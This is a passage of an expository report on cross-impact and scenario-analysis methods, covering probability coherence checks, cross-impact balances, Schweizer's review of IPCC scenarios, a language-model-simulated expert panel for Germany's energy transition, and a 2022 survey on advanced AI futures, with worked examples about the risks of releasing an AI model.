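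### Checking a pair of judgements

Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that a rival will release a similar model this year (event B), a 30% chance of widespread attacks (event A), and a 60% chance of attacks if the rival releases its model. Out of 100 imagined futures, the rival releases its model in 60, and attacks follow in 36 of those. But the expert's second estimate allows for attacks in only 30 futures. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A|B) × P(B) = 0.36, which is impossible because it exceeds P(A). Given the first two estimates, P(A|B) can be at most 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

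The general limits come from splitting A's probability into the part where B occurs and the part where it doesn't:

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × (1 − P(B))

The expert has not stated P(A|not B), but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the largest possible P(A|B), and setting it to 1 gives the smallest:

(P(A) + P(B) − 1)/P(B) ≤ P(A|B) ≤ P(A)/P(B)

If the left side is below 0, the lower limit is 0, and if the right side is above 1, the upper limit is 1. In this example the range is 0 to 0.5. The lower limit matters when both events are likely. In Gordon's example, with probabilities of 50% and 60%, both events must occur in at least 10 out of 100 futures, so the conditional probability of the first event given the second must be between 17% and 83%.

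A permitted value can still be implausible. If P(A|B) is 0.5, attacks happen only if the rival releases its model. An expert who thinks attacks would have a 10% chance without that release must either lower P(A|B) to about 0.43 or raise the overall chance of attacks. Gordon leaves such choices to the experts and regards what they learn in making them as one of the method's main benefits.

The limits apply only if the initial probabilities already take the other events into account. In the original approach, experts judged each event as if none of the others had occurred. The 30% would then be the chance of attacks without the rival's release, which does not conflict with a 60% chance of attacks with it. An assessment team has to tell its experts which kind of probability to estimate before it can call their estimates inconsistent.

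A matrix can pass this check in every cell and still contradict itself. Gordon's sample matrix gives event 1 a 25% chance and event 2 a 40% chance. It puts event 1 at 60% if event 2 occurs, and event 2 at 50% if event 1 occurs. Both conditional probabilities are within their limits, but the first implies a 24% chance that both events occur (0.4 × 0.6), and the second implies a 12.5% chance (0.25 × 0.5). Schindler cites Jackson and Lawton's observation that the rules of probability let analysts derive half of a matrix from the other half. A team could therefore ask for only half of the entries to save work, or ask for all of them and use the second half to catch mistakes.

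### What pairs of events leave open

Ten yes-or-no events can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. Because the probabilities of all the combinations add up to one, a full description needs 1,023 numbers. A coherent ten-event matrix supplies only 55, ten for the single events and 45 for the pairs, so the experts have not estimated the other 968.

A case with three events shows how much this can matter. Suppose each event has a 50% chance and each pair occurs together 25% of the time. Both of the following sets of 100 futures fit those figures exactly:

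| Outcome | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All three events occur | 0 | 25 |
| Exactly two occur | 75 | 0 |
| Exactly one occurs | 0 | 75 |
| None occurs | 25 | 0 |

The three events could be a wave of attacks, a patch backlog and the failure of a widely used backup service. The worst outcome, in which all three happen, would then be impossible in the first set of futures but would happen in a quarter of the second, even though both sets produce the same matrix.

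An expert's estimates can also be consistent for each pair of events but inconsistent for the whole set. For example, an expert could give each of three events a 50% chance and say that no two of them can both occur. The estimates for any two events are consistent, because one event can occur in half of the possible futures and the other event in the other half. But then there are no futures left in which the third event could occur, which contradicts its 50% chance.

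The simulation still produces a final probability for every event and a frequency for every combination. It has to fill in the missing numbers with its own rules, which put events in random order and multiply odds ratios. The frequency of a three-event disaster therefore comes partly from these rules, though it may look like an expert judgement. Gordon acknowledged that important interactions can involve three or more events, but thought asking about them would increase the work tremendously.

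### Arguments over inconsistent experts

By the early 1970s, forecasters agreed that experts' matrices were often incoherent but disagreed about what to do next. Norman Dalkey, who put conditional probabilities into the matrix in 1972, thought analysts had to correct experts' estimates because experts consider the links between events incompletely and unsystematically. He derived conditions for a coherent matrix, but warned that estimates for pairs of events were not enough to establish how likely a whole scenario was. Analysts would also have to ask about larger groups of events or find a better assumption to fill the gap.

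Rakesh Sarin's method was designed to prevent the contradictions. A program uses each answer to calculate the permitted range for the next one. An expert who has given attacks 30% and the rival's release 60% is told, before estimating the probability of attacks given the release, that it cannot exceed 50%. The program can also calculate ranges for three or more events together. Sarin argued that these ranges are often so narrow that analysts need not ask the expert for an estimate. This is true of some rare events, because if two events have a 2% chance of happening together, the chance that a third happens with them cannot exceed 2%. For the three events in the table, however, the range is too wide to skip the question, running from 0 to 25%.

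Enzer let the computer make the correction. If the estimates imply an impossible value for P(A|not B), the rule moves that value to 0 or 100%, whichever is closer, and recalculates P(A|B). In the rival-release example, the expert's figures imply that attacks have a −15% chance without the release. The rule changes this to 0 and lowers P(A|B) from 60% to 50%. Enzer assumed that the experts had the direction of the influence right and its size wrong. But the mistake might be in the 30% estimate for attacks, which the rule never changes.

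The French method SMIC-74, which Duperrin and Michel Godet published in 1974, corrects the whole matrix at once. Each expert gives the probability of every event alone, its probability if each other event occurs, and its probability if each other event does not. The program then assigns a probability to every combination of events. These probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one, so the output is always coherent. Within those limits, the program searches for the set that minimizes the sum of squared differences from the expert's answers. French analysts used SMIC to study aircraft construction, the nuclear industry and other subjects.

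SMIC also ranks the scenarios by probability, which is its weak point. Mitchell and Tydeman, who published a variation of the method in 1978, objected that many different sets of probabilities can fit the experts' answers equally well. Both columns in the table above would fit with no error, yet the probability that all three events occur is 25% in one column and zero in the other. The best fit may also spread one expert's mistake over several correct judgements. For a release decision, going back to the experts seems better where time allows, because they can explain which answer they would change. Schindler cites a review by Fischer and colleagues that recommends having the experts make individual estimates, discuss them face to face, and then estimate again individually. The review found this better than the anonymous feedback of a Delphi panel.

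Murray Turoff doubted that the experts were wrong. In Turoff's 1972 version, an expert estimates the probability of each event, then revises the estimates after being told that one event is certain to occur or not to occur. The program models the log odds of each event as a weighted sum of the other events' probabilities, plus a term for everything not on the list. The expert sees how this model behaves and changes the inputs until it behaves as expected. Turoff did not require the answers to satisfy the usual rules for conditional probabilities. Turoff and Banuls (2011) still describe the aim as inferring causal relationships by having a participant assume that an outcome is known.

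Schindler doubted that people could produce a consistent picture of a complex problem on demand, and without the ordinary rules there is little to expose their mistakes. Turoff's way of building scenarios is another drawback, because it gives only one scenario for each set of inputs. The program takes the event whose probability is closest to 0 or 1, assumes that it doesn't happen if the probability is near 0 or does if it is near 1, updates the other probabilities, and repeats. An event with a 5% chance would normally be ruled out at once, unless the analyst changed the inputs to look for it.

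Mitchell and Tydeman thought that much of the trouble came from the questions. Participants in their studies were often confused by questions about conditional probability, and many took "if B occurs" to mean that B occurs first. Suppose that attacks and a government restriction each have a 30% chance. An expert says that a restriction has an 80% chance if attacks come first, and that attacks have a 10% chance if the restriction comes first. Multiplying each answer by 30%, as the usual rule requires, gives two different chances that both events occur, 24% and 3%. But the answers describe different orders of events, so both may be right.

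They solved this by asking explicitly about order. Each pair of events has eight possible outcomes, depending on which event is settled first and whether each one happens. The experts answer questions such as "if attacks come first, how likely is a restriction?", and the program calculates the probabilities of the eight outcomes, then the ordinary conditional probabilities. A negative result means the experts' answers are contradictory. The method needs more estimates for each pair, but Schindler chose it for an experiment on a hypothetical crisis in South Asia, on the grounds that the questions are closer to how people think. The answers may not describe causes, however.

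Others gave up probabilities altogether. Julius Kane's KSIM, also from 1972, expresses trends such as car use and travel speed as shares of their maximums and models how they raise or lower one another over time. Some critics thought expert judgements were too weak a basis for complex calculations of any kind. Weimer-Jehle (2009) recounts this criticism in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* and proposes simple scores as the answer. There was a similar argument over scenarios in general. In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Millett (2014) says that practitioners who write scenarios by intuition have largely persuaded their successors not to attach probabilities, but he considers the question far from settled.

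Methods without probabilities spare experts from giving numbers they can't defend, but the results are less useful to decision-makers. An analyst cannot multiply a score of +2 by the harm of an attack, or compare the score with a limit on acceptable risk.

### Bounds on the risk

*Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (Jackson and Lawton, 1976) suggested replacing the random plays with a calculation of the highest and lowest possible probability that several events will occur together. Salo and colleagues (2022) developed a method of this kind for risk assessment. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) reports that they criticise cross-impact methods without probabilities because these methods can understate risk and because their consistency rules can leave very few scenarios or none.

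Salo and colleagues express a cross-impact as the factor by which one event changes the probability of another. This factor, P(A|B)/P(A), always equals P(B|A)/P(B), so each pair of events needs only one factor. Gordon's sample matrix violates this equality, since it gives a pair of events a factor of 2.4 in one direction and 1.25 in the other. The method of Salo and colleagues considers every set of probabilities that agrees with the experts' statements and finds the lowest and highest risk among them. Experts can leave questions unanswered, which widens the range.

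Suppose a developer fears a disaster that needs three things to happen in the same year: attacks on hospitals (30%), a patch backlog (50%) and the failure of a shared software supplier (20%). The experts judge that attacks and a backlog would coincide in 20% of futures, attacks and a supplier failure in 10%, and a backlog and a supplier failure in 12%. The chance of all three is at most 10%, because attacks and a supplier failure coincide in only 10% of futures. It is also at least 2%. Out of 100 futures, the supplier fails in only 20, but its failure coincides with attacks in 10 and with a backlog in 12, so at least two futures must contain all three.

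The judgements show that the risk is low enough if the developer would accept a 12% chance of this disaster, and too high if it would accept only 1%. If its limit is 5%, the judgements are inconclusive, and the developer has to ask the experts about the three events together. A simulation might have reported 4% for the same inputs, giving the developer no reason to ask. But the true risk could exceed the upper bound if a supplier failure and attacks would really coincide in 15% of futures.

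## Cross-impact balances in climate scenarios and AI-simulated expert panels

Cross-impact balances do not use probabilities. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed the method in 2001 and published a full description in 2006. Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023) report in *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* that more than 100 studies have used it, on subjects including public health, innovation and climate change.

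### The consistency rule

The analyst first lists the factors and gives each a few possible states. A scenario consists of one state for every factor. Experts then score the direct influence of each state of a factor on each state of every other factor, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

To test a scenario, the analyst takes the rows that belong to its states and adds them up, column by column. Each column total shows how much support the rest of the scenario gives to one state. The scenario is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than the one in the scenario. In symbols:

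θ_j(l) = Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l), and the scenario is consistent if θ_j(z_j) ≥ θ_j(l) for every factor j and every state l

Here z_i is the state of factor i in the scenario, C_ij(z_i, l) is the score for that state's influence on state l of factor j, and θ_j(l) is the total for state l.

Suppose a developer wants to know which combinations of release, misuse and regulation could last. Its experts fill in this matrix, in which each row influences the columns:

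| | Open release | Restricted release | High misuse | Low misuse | Strict regulation | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | | | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted release | | | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| High misuse | 0 | 0 | | | +3 | −3 |
| Low misuse | 0 | 0 | | | 0 | 0 |
| Strict regulation | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Light regulation | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | | |

Consider open release with high misuse and light regulation. Light regulation favours open release (+1 against −1), and open release favours high misuse (+2 against −2), so those two factors pass. But high misuse favours strict regulation (+3 against −3), so light regulation fails and the scenario is inconsistent. Three factors with two states each make eight scenarios:

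| Release | Misuse | Regulation | Factors with a better-supported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | High | Strict | Release |
| Open | High | Light | Regulation |
| Open | Low | Strict | Release, misuse |
| Open | Low | Light | Misuse |
| Restricted | High | Strict | Misuse |
| Restricted | High | Light | All three |
| Restricted | Low | Strict | None |
| Restricted | Low | Light | Release |

Only the scenario with restricted release, low misuse and strict regulation passes. Strict regulation keeps the release restricted, which keeps misuse low. But nothing keeps regulation strict, because low misuse gives both kinds of regulation a score of 0, and the rule lets a tie pass. Weimer-Jehle calls such a scenario marginally consistent.

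Now suppose the experts decide that legislators relax when little goes wrong, so that low misuse favours light regulation (+1) over strict (−1). The only consistent scenario then becomes inconsistent, and no other becomes consistent. If the system starts with restricted release, low misuse and strict regulation, it returns to that state after six steps: regulation becomes light, the release becomes open, misuse rises, regulation tightens, the developer restricts the release again, and misuse falls.

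This is a believable story about policy, but it rests on two scores that each moved by one point. An analyst can detect this weakness from the margin, the gap between a chosen state's total and that of its best alternative. A scenario's margin is the smallest such gap across its factors, and in the original matrix it is 0. If the experts had instead thought that low misuse slightly favours strict regulation, by +1 to −1, the margin would be 2 and a small error in one score would not change the result. A list of consistent scenarios that omits their margins can make a result that depends on a tie look well supported.

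Only the differences between scores in a group matter. Weimer-Jehle proves that adding the same number to every score in a group leaves the results unchanged, so +2 and −2 are equivalent to +4 and 0. Two experts who give different scores may therefore agree completely. Having each group of scores sum to zero, as in the example, makes the matrix easier to read and reminds experts that whatever promotes one state hinders its alternatives.

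The calculation also shows indirect links. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, and only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion because they each listen to Helen, although neither directly influences the other. A checklist with separate entries for Tom and Ray would show that they hold the same opinion, but not that Helen's influence is the reason.

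Consistency in this sense describes a scenario, given a set of scores, while coherence describes the judgements themselves. Experts who wrongly believed that open release reduces misuse would still get consistent scenarios from their matrix, and the method has no equivalent of the limits on P(A|B) to expose contradictory scores. Like Enzer's odds ratios, the method also counts an influence twice when two events duplicate each other's effect.

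### Following the inconsistent scenarios

Analysts can find consistent scenarios by checking every combination of factor states, but this becomes slow when there are many factors. They can instead start from any scenario, move each inconsistent factor to its best-supported state, and repeat until the scenario stops changing or begins to cycle. The usual version moves all inconsistent factors at once. Other versions move only the most inconsistent factor, or the first inconsistent one on the list.

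All the versions lead to the same consistent scenarios, but the paths and cycles can differ. In the changed example, updating all the factors at once makes open release, low misuse and strict regulation switch to their opposites and back indefinitely. Updating one factor at a time removes this flip and leaves only the six-step cycle. The flip would be a poor prediction because it requires a developer, its users and a legislature to act at the same moment, each responding to conditions that the others are changing.

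Schweizer and colleagues show how much it can matter whether factors change all at once or one at a time. Their model uses expert scores and covers population, income and education, each with three states, for a total of 27 scenarios. When all factors change at once, 15 starting scenarios lead to low population with high income and high education. Eight lead to a loop between two scenarios, and three lead to high population with medium income and education. The poverty trap, with high population, low income and low education, is reached only from itself. When the factors change one at a time in a fixed order, the loop disappears and six starting scenarios lead to the trap.

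If these counts were read as probabilities, the trap would have a 4% chance with one version and a 22% chance with the other, even though both use the same expert scores. Schweizer and colleagues treat the counts as a rough sign of a scenario's importance and do not expect the steps to mirror real behaviour. They also tried versions in which the factors move at random. In these, the system tends to leave the scenario with high population and medium income and education, although that scenario passes the ordinary test. The random versions gave more information about how one scenario might turn into another, but sometimes less about where the system would settle.

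The steps are especially misleading for irreversible changes. Schweizer and colleagues give the example of a technological breakthrough, which a later step might cancel. Releasing downloadable weights is also irreversible. In the release example, strict regulation pushes an open release back to a restricted one, but this cannot happen with downloadable weights, so the system would stay at open release, high misuse and strict regulation. The ordinary rule rejects that scenario as inconsistent, although it is probably the one the developer most needs to consider.

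Analysts can fix this by letting a state support itself, which Weimer-Jehle's mathematics allows, although standard matrices leave those cells at zero. If open release promotes itself by +3 and hinders restricted release by −3, then under strict regulation open release totals +1 and restricted release totals −1. The bad outcome is then consistent, as well as the good one. But analysts have to recognize that the release is irreversible and change the matrix themselves, because they cannot learn this from the calculation.

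### The climate panel's scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions based on four storylines about population, economic growth, technology and politics. The panel presented the scenarios as equally plausible, and its later assessments based their climate projections on them.

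Vanessa Schweizer used cross-impact balances to check climate scenarios in a 2010 doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University. In the *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer described the aim as countering overconfidence, the tendency to consider too narrow a range of outcomes. Schweizer broke each storyline into judgements about pairs of factors and calculated whether the parts supported one another, rather than asking whether the whole storyline sounded plausible.

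They did so to very different degrees. Some of the panel's scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable conditions that would tend to change. An unstable scenario can still happen, and a world in the middle of an energy transition might well look like one. But it is less likely to describe the long run, which is what the panel used all of its scenarios to do.

More importantly, Schweizer found that the panel had neglected highly carbon-intensive futures. These scenarios, some with emissions that might exceed anything in the panel's set, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when Schweizer changed the scores. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, likewise found that the four main storylines varied widely in consistency and that the panel's set under-represented carbon-intensive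 futures. The scenarios with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the scores for global environmental policy. Because low emissions needed policy to sustain them, Schweizer recommended making energy and emissions policy explicit factors.

Schweizer also wrote that the study had anticipated observations that global emissions were tracking the highest rates the panel had considered. This is weaker support than it seems, because the observations date from 2006 to 2008 and were available before the dissertation was finished, and a few years of rapid growth are little evidence for a scenario that covers a century. Growth in fossil-fuel emissions then slowed in the 2010s. Neither development refutes the analysis, which claimed that carbon-intensive futures were internally consistent and deserved more attention, not that they were likely.

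Schweizer cites a finding that past long-term forecasts of American energy demand were on average nearly 75% too high. Overconfident experts can err in either direction, so a method that finds neglected high-emission futures does not show that emissions will be high.

The episode shows that the method can improve coverage. Storyline writers had started from a few futures they could imagine, whereas the matrix let analysts check every combination of the listed states. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) concluded from this that the method should be useful for constructing the next round of climate scenarios. An assessor of a frontier model could similarly use it to look for self-supporting combinations of misuse, competition and regulation that no participant in a brainstorm mentioned. However, the method cannot add a factor that is missing from the list. The panel's low-emission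 futures looked shaky partly because the analysis gave too small a role to policy, which the algorithm could not correct.

### A language model plays the experts

The main practical obstacle is the amount of work. Fifteen factors make 210 ordered pairs, and if each factor has three states, every pair needs nine scores. Discussing all 1,890 scores for two minutes each would take 63 hours. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, gave this work to a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to study Germany's energy transition up to 2050.

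The model played five experts, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. Under its instructions, the experts had to challenge one another and avoid converging too quickly. On each item, every expert had to take a position and give reasons, and the panel then had to settle on one answer. The model worked through the items in batches, with reminders of the task in between, because it could handle only a limited amount of text at a time.

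The simulated panel chose 15 factors, such as the strictness of policy, the role of hydrogen and public acceptance, and defined three states for each. It then agreed on each score and a confidence rating for it from 1 to 5. Finally, it set the starting conditions for 2025 and a few special rules. One rule strengthens the effect of fast permits on building the electricity grid only when public acceptance is high. This is a simple way to record an interaction between three factors, which an ordinary matrix of pairs leaves out.

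The panel found stronger evidence that bad outcomes lead to stricter policy than that good outcomes lead to laxer policy, so it scored the two effects unequally. The release example has a similar asymmetry, in which high misuse strongly affects regulation and low misuse has no effect. In that example, the choice between a weak effect and none determines whether any scenario is stable. A reader can at least check the transcript to see why the panel made such a choice.

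Fifteen factors with three states each can combine in more than 14 million ways. Ross and Ross did not check them all, but simulated 10,000 histories from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. Each history works as follows:

1. The program varies every score at random around the panel's value. The typical variation ranges from 0.2 points where the panel was most confident to 1.5 where it was least confident, and it grows by half by 2050.
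2. It adds a further disturbance to the matrix in each period, in case the influences themselves change.
3. It moves factors to their best-supported states until the scenario settles, while disturbing the totals as well. Part of this disturbance carries over to the next period, so that a shock can last.
4. Between periods, a few factors, including public acceptance and the strictness of policy, may move at random with chances that the panel has set.

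If an analyst adds small random errors to the original matrix in the release example, the tie over regulation breaks towards strict regulation in about half the runs and towards light regulation in the rest. The single consistent scenario would therefore survive in about 50% of runs, whereas with a margin of 2 it would survive in nearly all of them. Decision-makers can judge how far to trust a scenario much better from this share than from a statement that it passed.

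In the German simulation, histories increasingly ended up on track for net zero emissions because the panel's scores favour that state as policy, renewable energy and the grid develop. A second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders such as industry, unions and environmental groups, then chose one history from a shortlist. It scored each history on shared criteria, totalled the scores using each stakeholder's own weights, and averaged the totals. A third panel, of three modelling experts, turned the chosen history into carbon prices, costs and other numbers for energy models.

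The chosen history is not a forecast, because Ross and Ross instructed the stakeholder panel to prefer histories that reach net zero by 2050, and earlier screening had removed those with backsliding, late rushes or large jumps that lacked a credible story. These filters may suit an energy model that needs a smooth baseline, but they would be dangerous in a release assessment, where a sudden jump in misuse or an abrupt government ban may be the main thing to prepare for.

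Some events in the history also have no cause within it. Policy stays moderately strict until 2045, when it tightens and emissions fall. The tightening is one of the random moves from step 4 and has no political cause in the history, though a reader might look for one. Ross and Ross warn that causal language in the storyline is interpretation and that the workshop does not establish causes.

The numbers can also be inconsistent with one another. In the third workshop, the procedure did not enforce necessary totals, such as requiring energy demand by sector to add up to total demand. A modeller can correct this afterwards, but a scenario can pass the consistency rule even when the numbers in the assessment built on it do not add up.

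### What the AI panel proved

Ross and Ross kept the full transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, and call this openness a "Glass Box" validation standard. A critic can look up any score and read the argument for it. Few human workshops leave such a record, and their reports often omit dissent. But knowing how the simulated panel reached a score doesn't establish that the score is right. The transcripts would also take about 17 hours to read, so most users will check only a few entries.

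No human panel scored the same matrix for comparison, and because the history runs to 2050, it cannot be checked against real events soon. The study does show that one model can complete the whole procedure and produce usable output. Ross and Ross estimate that this takes days instead of months and costs almost nothing per additional run, which could help regions and organisations that cannot afford expert workshops.

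The 10,000 runs all start from one matrix, which one model produced in one series of workshops, so they should not be read as a large sample of opinion. They are enough to bring the margin of error on the share of histories reaching net zero down to about one percentage point at most, but they cannot show whether the model would have produced a noticeably different matrix on another day.

Repeating the workshop would be a better test and would cost little. A team could ask for the matrix 20 times with the same instructions and see which scores change, then reword the instructions, and then use other models. Ross and Ross mention the last option as a "council-of-AIs", in which a different model plays each expert. Scores that moved from +2 to −1 between repetitions would be a poor basis for a release decision, whatever their confidence ratings. Stable scores could still be wrong, but the team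 would at least know that they reflected the model and not chance variation in a single conversation.

The language model's matrix is also a causal map, which Ross and Ross display as a network with thicker arrows for stronger influences. Schweizer and colleagues note that scores in cross-impact balances can come from experts, published literature or even correlation coefficients, and a language model learns from text that mixes all three. When it gives strict policy a score of +2 for promoting renewable energy, it may be drawing on evidence that the policy works, on the observation that the two occur together, or on how often people claim that the policy works, and the arrow looks the same in each case. The transcript records a reason for each score, but a fluent reason is not evidence that the score depended on it.

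### Stress tests and the trouble with a single band

Scenario studies often present one central path, sometimes with an uncertainty band. Ross, citing Pindyck (2013) and Rosen (2025), objects that this is often insufficient for policy or strategy, because decision-makers need to know why outcomes differ as well as by how much. A band from low to high misuse could reflect a single shock, two different views of how attackers behave, or doubts about every score in the matrix. A developer would respond differently in each case, for example by preparing for the shock, commissioning research to settle the dispute about attackers, or delaying a decision if none of the scores were reliable.

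Ross's answer is to run the sources of variation as separate experiments. Using the AI panel's German matrix, Ross simulated 500 histories for each of these conditions:

| Condition | What changes | Question for a release assessment |
|---|---|---|
| One strong shock | A much larger disturbance in 2030 | Would one major attack push the system off course? |
| Different worlds | A different version of the matrix for the whole history | What if rivals react more strongly than expected? |
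| Uncertain influences | Scores vary, and the variation grows with time | What if the experts have misjudged the links? |
| Background noise | Ordinary random disturbances only | How much would outcomes vary anyway? |

In nearly every condition, the share of histories ending in high emissions stayed at or near zero. A small group of them, 14 out of 500 (2.8%), appeared only when the influences were uncertain. An analyst using only the panel's central scores would probably have missed it. The ability to reveal such rare outcomes is the approach's most useful feature for a release decision, since standard methods tend to miss rare catastrophes.

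The 2.8% depends on how fast the uncertainty grows and is not the probability of high emissions. Ross let the uncertainty grow much faster than the simulated panel had. The typical variation in a score rises by its original amount in every period, so over six periods, as in the earlier study, it would become six times as large, compared with the one and a half times chosen by the panel. A score in which the panel had little confidence would then vary by about nine points on a six-point-wide scale, so most draws would land on −3 or +3. A slower increase would presumably give fewer surprises. Ross describes many of these settings as conventional or illustrative and does not claim that the results would hold under other choices.

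The causes are also not fully separated. The "different worlds" condition changes both the matrix and the size of the shocks, so a difference between two worlds could come from either. Ross acknowledges this and treats the comparison as qualitative. A developer could fix this by varying the matrix and the shock size separately, which requires more runs but no more experts.

Another result casts doubt on the consistency rule. In the shock condition, Ross limited how many factors could move within a period, so the system did not always have time to settle. On average, 43% of the periods ended in an inconsistent scenario. If real institutions adjust this slowly, much of the future will consist of combinations that the ordinary method discards. The months after a frontier release are a plausible example, because attackers have adapted while patches are incomplete and legislators have only begun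 to draft a rule. An assessment that listed only the consistent scenarios would describe where things might settle but omit these months, when most of the damage occurs.

Ross also warns against mistaking elicitation for identification, which in economics and statistics means showing that data can determine an influence. Simulating elicited beliefs produces curves and error bands that make them look like measurements, but it adds no data. Ross considers it inadmissible to present the simulated paths as an analysis of how a real system adjusts, and thinks some users of the method have already gone too far in applying it to evaluate policies.

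### When the experts share one mind

Panels help because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the panel combines their answers. If n equally accurate experts have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. Five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.3 independent experts. Five characters played by the same model might have a correlation of 0.9, which would make them equivalent to about 1.1, and adding a thousand more characters would hardly change that. Both correlations are illustrative, and no one has measured how correlated the characters' errors are in the German panel.

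The characters can still be useful, because a model that has to answer for unions and then for investors may bring up considerations that it would leave out of a single answer. In the German study, the industry character pressed for rapid grid expansion, while the civil society character gave more weight to public acceptance and land use. But agreement between the characters is weak evidence that a score is right, and their confidence ratings are not an independent check, because the same model produces all of them. If the model gives a wrong score high confidence, the simulation will hardly vary that score, and the error will look like a robust result.

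Human experts also share mistakes. They read the same journals, attend the same conferences and sometimes defer to the most senior person in the room. The climate panel, for example, neglected carbon-intensive futures. The relevant comparison is between a simulated panel and the human panel an assessor could actually convene. A simulated panel might be an improvement for a small team that could not afford a human one, but cost does not justify the substitution for a large AI developer.

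Using several models would help to the extent that their errors differ, but the benefit may be smaller than the number of models suggests because they learn from much of the same public text. A human panel could score a random sample of perhaps 100 of the 1,890 entries without seeing the model's answers. Comparing the two sets of scores would give a direct estimate of how much they disagree and show whether the disagreements have a pattern. The brainstorming workshops described earlier suggest one pattern to check for. In them, GPT-4.1 concentrated on what a model could or could not do, while people thought more about systemic and long-term effects. A simulated panel with the same tendency would understate how rivals and governments respond to a release, and this would be easy to miss because every cell in the matrix would still have a number.

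A language model has no obvious stake in German electricity, but when it assesses an AI release, it may be closely related to the system being released. A developer might ask its current model to score how far releasing the successor would promote misuse. The developer's training of the current model, including on how to talk about safety and the company, could unintentionally shift the scores. If the successor has inherited a flaw from the current model, such as a blind spot about a kind of manipulation, the current model may overlook the risk that flaw creates. And if the successor can do things that no earlier model could, the current model has to guess at their effects from text written before those capabilities existed. Human experts also face this last difficulty, but they can test the new model and change their minds.

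Circularity can also arise over time, because later models will train on any AI-written assessments that developers publish. A future simulated panel might then agree with today's, and the agreement would look like confirmation even though the later model had trained on the earlier panel's answers. Labelling AI-generated scores and excluding them from counts of expert opinion would reduce the problem. The same labels would be useful in estimates of cyber risk, where simulated experts also supply some of the numbers.

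Testing a simulated panel on past events has the same problem as the Minuteman exercise, in which Gordon and Hayward already knew that the missiles were in service. A model asked in 2026 to score the factors behind the staged release of GPT-2 has been trained on text about what followed, so it could give sensible scores by recalling the outcome. A fair test would need either a model whose training data ends before the release, or dated and clearly defined forecasts that the panel records now and people check later. Those forecasts would need to be more than scores from −3 to +3, because no event can show that a +2 should have been a +1.

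## The 2022 AI futures survey and the problem of correlation and cause

Ross and Ross used a language model in place of experts. Four years earlier, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) surveyed people about how advanced AI might develop and turned their answers into four scenarios in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, which was published in *Futures* in 2023. Koessler and Schuett class the study as cross-impact analysis, which makes it an early application of the technique to AI. Kilian and colleagues call their method general morphological analysis. The difference matters because they never asked anyone how one development would affect another.

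In a morphological analysis, analysts divide a problem into dimensions, list a few possible conditions for each, and form every combination that takes one condition from each dimension. A small group of experts then usually compares the conditions two at a time and strikes out pairs that cannot occur together. The method resembles cross-impact balances, in which the dimensions are called factors and the conditions are called states. But the experts only judge whether two conditions are compatible, not how strongly one promotes the other.

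### Ratings for 46 conditions

Kilian and colleagues chose 14 dimensions. Six concern the technology, three concern competition and the main dangers, and five concern who develops AI and how they control it. The paper reports 47 conditions, but its results table and appendix each list 46. Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. The paper reports the same figure, so the miscount did not affect the calculation.

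The respondents came from AI companies, universities, government, and forums and conferences on AI risk. They rated how likely each condition was and how large an impact it would have on society and security if it occurred. Kilian and colleagues received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. The average ratings for two of the dimensions were:

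| Dimension | Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of advanced AI | Under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| | 20 to 40 years | 59 | 66 |
| | Over 40 years | 34 | 43 |
| Spread of advanced AI | Widely available | 40 | 49 |
| | Several leading companies | 56 | 66 |
| | One laboratory or government programme | 75 | 38 |

The three likelihoods for the arrival date add up to 151. If these were probabilities, they could not add up to much more than 100, because advanced AI can only arrive once and the survey's first two periods overlap by only a few years. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each condition independently, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100. It's safest to read them as scores, although the paper often presents them as percentages.

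### How the ratings became scenarios

Kilian and colleagues filled each cell of their matrix by averaging the two conditions' separate ratings, not by judging how the conditions are related. For example, human-level AI had a likelihood of 51 and a "competitive takeoff", in which rivals deliberately push for rapid progress, had 55, so the pair got 53.

A 53% probability of both conditions occurring together would be impossible, because it exceeds the 51% chance of the less likely condition. Averaging would overstate the joint probability of every pair whose ratings differ. It would also give 53 to any other pair rated 51 and 55, whether the two conditions reinforce each other, work against each other or are unrelated.

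This left 1,120 pairs. That is more than the 1,035 that 46 conditions can form, perhaps because the survey also covered three superintelligence scenarios. Kilian and colleagues then used k-means clustering, which sorts data points into a chosen number of groups so that the points in each group have similar values. They chose four groups, assigned each condition to the group where it scored highest, and wrote a story for each:

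- **Balancing Act:** AI develops slowly in a world of closed borders, and advanced systems arrive after about 2062.
- **Accelerating Change:** Large technology companies gain power over governments as progress outpaces institutions.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** Many limited AI systems interact across networks and become hard to control.
- **Emergence:** A secret programme outside the West makes a sudden breakthrough during an arms race, before 2042.

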